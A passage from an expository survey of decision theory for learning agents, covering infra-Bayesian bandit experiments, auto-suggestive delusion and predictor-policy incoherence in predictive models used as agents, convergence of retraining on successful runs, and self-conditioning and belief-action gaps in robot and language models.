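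In another experiment, the agent chooses between two arms of a gambling machine whose chances of paying out may change at every step. Arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes arm 2, which guarantees at least 0.4 on average. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison is certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some of them take arm 1. Aryal and colleagues grant that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also take arm 2.

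Their most informative experiment involves learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent considers the worse of the two possibilities. Some of the Bayesian agents always take the action with the highest expected reward, and the others use Thompson sampling. *Regret* is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world.

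| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
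| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than Bayesian agents that are wrongly almost certain that the world is safe, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with an accurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is 39.6, about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. The figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to its regret, so a median of 39.6 means that it pulled the worse arm 99 times. It had learned which arm gave rewards more often and avoided it, because any trap would be on that arm.

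## Predictive models used as agents

The learners in the previous section improve by trying actions and observing the rewards they receive. An engineer can also build an agent by training a model to predict the next step in records of what others did, then having it carry out the actions it predicts. A model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can play chess this way.

Records usually contain bad play as well as good, so the engineer prompts the model for a successful run. A *Decision Transformer*, for example, learns from sequences of states, actions and returns, where a return is the total reward still to come. To use it as an agent, the engineer enters a high return and the model generates actions consistent with it. If R stands for success, the model in situation s takes action a with probability P(a | s, R). This is the share who took a among recorded actors who were in s and went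 on to succeed.

That share depends on what the actors knew when they chose and on how well they played afterwards. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses what goes wrong when the actors had information that the model lacks. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) adds the case where the actors played worse afterwards than the model would. A larger model or more data of the same kind fixes neither problem, because a forecast that is perfect for the recorded actors can still be wrong when the model acts in their place.

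### Treating one's own action as evidence

Ortega and colleagues imagine two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show which box he opened and what he found, but not how he knew. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that the expert will find the prize in whichever box he opens. When the model acts, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the real chance is one half.

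This error, called *auto-suggestive delusion*, occurs when the model treats an action it generated as evidence of an observation that nobody made. To avoid it, the model has to treat its own actions as interventions, as a CDT agent does, and learn only from their results. Its probability for each box then stays at one half until it looks.

The delusion can persist through repeated bad results. In another of Ortega and colleagues' examples, one of a gambling machine's five arms pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent of the time. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose a model imitating the expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The model initially gave arm 3 a 20 per cent chance of being the best, and the failure should lower this to about 8 per cent. But if the model also counts its own pull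 as the expert's, the probability rises to 33 per cent.

If the model counts its own pulls as evidence, each pull of arm 3 multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by 6, and a failure divides them by only 3. Even a failed pull therefore doubles the odds, so the model can become certain that arm 3 is the best even if every pull fails. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. Two of the three runs settled mostly on a wrong arm when the model counted its pulls as evidence. When it treated them as interventions instead, all three runs explored more and came to favour the best arm.

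A language model's input contains both its own output and text written by people. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that can't identify a paper's author and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The text now names Maxwell as the author, and people who write such sentences usually know who the author is, so the model continues as if the guess were a fact. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the model's observations reveal most of what the human writers knew. It can be large when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't gather more information.

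A proposed remedy is to train the model with an expert available. The model chooses its own action, the expert reveals what they would have done in the same position, and training raises the probability of the expert's action. Recordings can't replace a live expert in general, because once the model departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have followed.

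### Expecting to play badly later

A model shows *predictor-policy incoherence*, a term used by Douglas and colleagues, when it chooses as if a less competent agent will make its later choices. It avoids plans that need several good moves in a row, even when it would make them all.

In a hypothetical game, a safe first move succeeds with probability 0.6 whatever follows. A risky first move succeeds with probability 0.9 if the right second move follows, and never otherwise. The recorded actors chose the two first moves equally often and found the right second move half the time. The risky move therefore succeeded in 45 per cent of the records where someone tried it. Among successful runs, its share is

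(0.5 × 0.45) / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.43.

A model conditioned on success takes the risky move 43 per cent of the time. When it does, it always makes the right second move, because every successful run in the records that began with the risky move continued that way. Its chance of success after the risky move is 0.9, twice the chance implied by its first choice. The model fails the forecasting half of the consistency condition, much like the agent that never entered the second room because it predicted that it probably would not press the button.

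Correcting the forecast would not be enough to make the model choose well. If the model used 0.9 as the risky move's chance of success but still started from the actors' even split, it would take that move 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent of the time, because conditioning on success weights each action by how often it succeeds. An agent that maximises its chance of success would take the risky move every time.

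The engineer can improve the model by letting it play, keeping the runs that succeed, and training it on those. The right second move now always follows the risky one, so each round multiplies the odds of the risky move by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5:

| Policy | Takes the risky move | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| recorded actors | 50% | 52.5% |
| model conditioned on success | 43% | 72.9% |
| after one retraining | 53% | 75.9% |
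| after two | 63% | 78.8% |
| after ten | 98% | 89.3% |

### When retraining leads to the best policy

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to an optimal policy in any problem with finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps, and a single success or failure at the end. They define a policy's incoherence as the amount by which conditioning on success would change it, summed over all states. A policy with zero incoherence is a fixed point, since conditioning leaves it unchanged. Incoherence approaches zero as the retraining continues.

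With only one choice to make, k rounds of conditioning multiply each action's original probability by the kth power of its chance of success, then rescale. As k grows, the probability concentrates on the actions with the highest chance of success. With several choices, the proof works backwards from the last one, which improves whatever the earlier choices are. Once the later choices have settled, each earlier choice behaves like a single choice.

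The theorem requires *full support*, meaning that the original policy gives every action a positive probability in every state. This is needed because conditioning can't make a zero probability positive. If none of the recorded actors had taken the risky move, the model would always play safe, and that policy is also a fixed point.

Rare actions satisfy the condition, but it can take many rounds of retraining for them to become common. Suppose the recorded actors found the right second move only 1 per cent of the time. The conditioned model would then take the risky move about 1.5 per cent of the time and would need 11 rounds of retraining to take it more than half the time. The theorem also assumes exact probabilities. If the engineer kept 100 successful runs from the conditioned model, there would be an 11 per cent chance that none included the risky move.

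Douglas and colleagues' proof wrongly states that equally good actions keep their original proportions. If the safe move in the example also succeeded with probability 0.9, the conditioned model would take the risky move a third of the time and keep that proportion, although the actors chose the two moves equally often. The final policy would still be optimal, so the error doesn't affect the main result.

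An earlier proof supports the theorem. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) studies a method that retrains a policy on its own runs, giving more weight to those with higher returns. The paper proves that this method reaches an optimal policy if the learner can represent every policy exactly, which a neural network generally can't.

Some popular methods also learn from runs that missed their goal by relabeling them with the result they did achieve, so a game played to win but lost becomes an example of how to lose. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr et al., 2025) shows that this leads to optimal policies in deterministic environments and, under certain conditions, to nearly optimal ones where chance has only a tiny effect. In other environments,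 the resulting policies may not be close to optimal.

Relabelling can teach a model to choose the worse action. Suppose action A wins with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.6, and the engineer asks for a win in half the runs and a loss in the other half. The model starts by choosing evenly between A and B. If it learns from all relabelled runs, its chance of choosing A when asked to win is 60, 50 and 42 per cent after the first three rounds, and it continues towards zero. This happens because the model mostly chooses B when asked to lose, and many of those runs win by luck and become examples of how to win. If the model learns only from runs that achieved what the engineer asked for, the figures are 60, 69 and 77 per cent, and they approach 100.

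Retraining also removes auto-suggestive delusion, without an expert. A model that opens boxes at random finds the prize half the time, so a model trained on those runs predicts a one-half chance of finding it. It still has no information about which box holds the prize. The results must come from the environment, however. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on text it wrote will only confirm its delusions.

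### A padlock and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested both effects with small transformer models. In their first game, a padlock opens when its 15 switches all match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five vary. In the training records, experts who knew the whole code flipped only the switches that didn't match it. A model can learn the ten fixed digits from these records but has to guess the other five.

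After flipping the last switches, the trained model was almost certain that the lock would open, as it always had for the experts. The researchers measured the delusion by the divergence between the model's forecast and the true chance of opening. They then trained the model further on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures:

| Model | Delusion | Opens the lock |
|---|---|---|
| trained on expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
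| then trained on its own attempts | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| trained only on random play | not measured | 0.05% |

For comparison, a forecaster who is certain of an event with a true chance of one in four has a divergence of 1.386. Retraining cut the delusion to about an eighth of its previous level but hardly changed how often the model opened the lock. A player who sets the first ten switches correctly and flips each of the others at most once tries at most six of the 32 combinations, so it succeeds at most 19 per cent of the time. Both models succeeded less often than that. The retrained model had largely stopped predicting success, but being able to try again seems to have helped it little.

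The tic-tac-toe experiment tested predictor-policy incoherence. The researchers trained a Decision Transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games, most of which contain poor moves. They asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random, recorded 10,000 of its games, trained it on them, and repeated the process. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. The results are averages over four repetitions of the experiment:

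| Model asked to win | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before retraining | 0.7125 | 0.6150 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| after one round | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| after two rounds | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose even for games in which the model moved second, although it always moved first in the games used for retraining. But most of the improvement came in the first round, and a perfect player would score much higher against random moves. Incoherence fell in the first round and rose in the second, ending above its starting value for games in which the model moved first. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence disappears eventually, but the experiment supports the claim about performance better than the explanation for it.

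### Robots that predict what they will see

Some recent robot controllers, called *world action models*, predict both the robot's actions and the camera images that should follow. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) checked whether the two agree by running the predicted actions in simulation and comparing the resulting observation with the predicted one. They call the match *action-state consistency* and score it as exp(−0.1d), where d is the distance between the two observations in the model's internal representation. This tests the forecasting half of the consistency condition over a short stretch of behaviour.

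The two models tested were Cosmos-Policy, which predicts actions and images together, and LingBot-VA, which predicts the images first and then works out which actions would produce them. Successful attempts generally had higher consistency scores than failed ones on the same task. If one picks a successful and a failed attempt at random, the successful one has the higher normalised score about 77 per cent of the time for Cosmos-Policy and 88 per cent for LingBot-VA. These figures leave out the tasks on which failures scored higher on average, so they overstate how well the score would work on a new task.

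Failures scored higher than successes on some tasks, such as turning on a tap, because the robot had stalled. Ruan and colleagues call this *background collapse*. When nothing moves, the next image is easy to predict, so a stalled robot can forecast its observations almost perfectly, and the accuracy of its forecast is not evidence of a good policy.

Ruan and colleagues also used agreement between forecasts to choose actions. The model generates eight candidate plans, averages the futures it predicts for them, and carries out the plan whose predicted future is closest to the average. This raised Cosmos-Policy's success rate from 66.6 to 67.3 per cent on 24 kitchen tasks, about the same as choosing by the model's estimates of value (67.4 per cent). With 50 attempts per task, the standard error of each rate is about 1.4 percentage points, so the gain could easily be chance. LingBot-VA's improvement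 from 90.2 to 93.0 per cent on a set of two-armed tasks is more promising, but it is also inconclusive because there were only ten attempts per task.

### Language models after reinforcement learning

A language model may also base what it writes next on its earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. At each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best of an initial group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If the error rate were a constant 1 per cent per turn, it would take 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

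To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning* and attribute it to training that rewards the most likely continuation of a text. After a page of bad arithmetic, for example, the likely continuation is more bad arithmetic. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate after a long history of correct answers, but still did worse after a history of errors.

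This resembles the failures that Ortega and Douglas describe, because the model's own output shapes its forecast of what comes next. But the dictionary was visible and the task needed no planning, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a missing observation or of low expectations of later play. Sinha and colleagues also read published records of failed agents and judged that similar patterns appeared in roughly 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33 per cent on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks). Those judgements are subjective, and an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons.

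Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. But the set-up also removed their earlier reasoning from the text, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped models without this training, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also found that the difficulty of each step matters. In its tests, the model could keep a counter that only went up by 1 each time, even where it had failed to keep a running total.

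A gap between what a model represents and what it does can outlast reinforcement learning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained partly by reinforcement learning. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid shown as text. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and its preferences from its moves. They then measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs.

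This *belief-action gap* averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. The beliefs that the researchers decoded became less precise with reasoning, so more precise beliefs about the grid don't explain the smaller gap. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated preferences predicted only 29 per cent of new moves without reasoning and 45 per cent with it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. In three failures that don't depend on those estimates, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved in that direction anyway.

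These mistakes concern the other half of the consistency condition, which requires that the policy be one the agent would choose given its forecast. Neither Sinha and colleagues nor Okcu and colleagues tested whether a language model avoids plans that rely on its own later skill. Douglas and colleagues expect further training on a model's own output to reduce this avoidance, but they left testing this on full-scale language models to future work.
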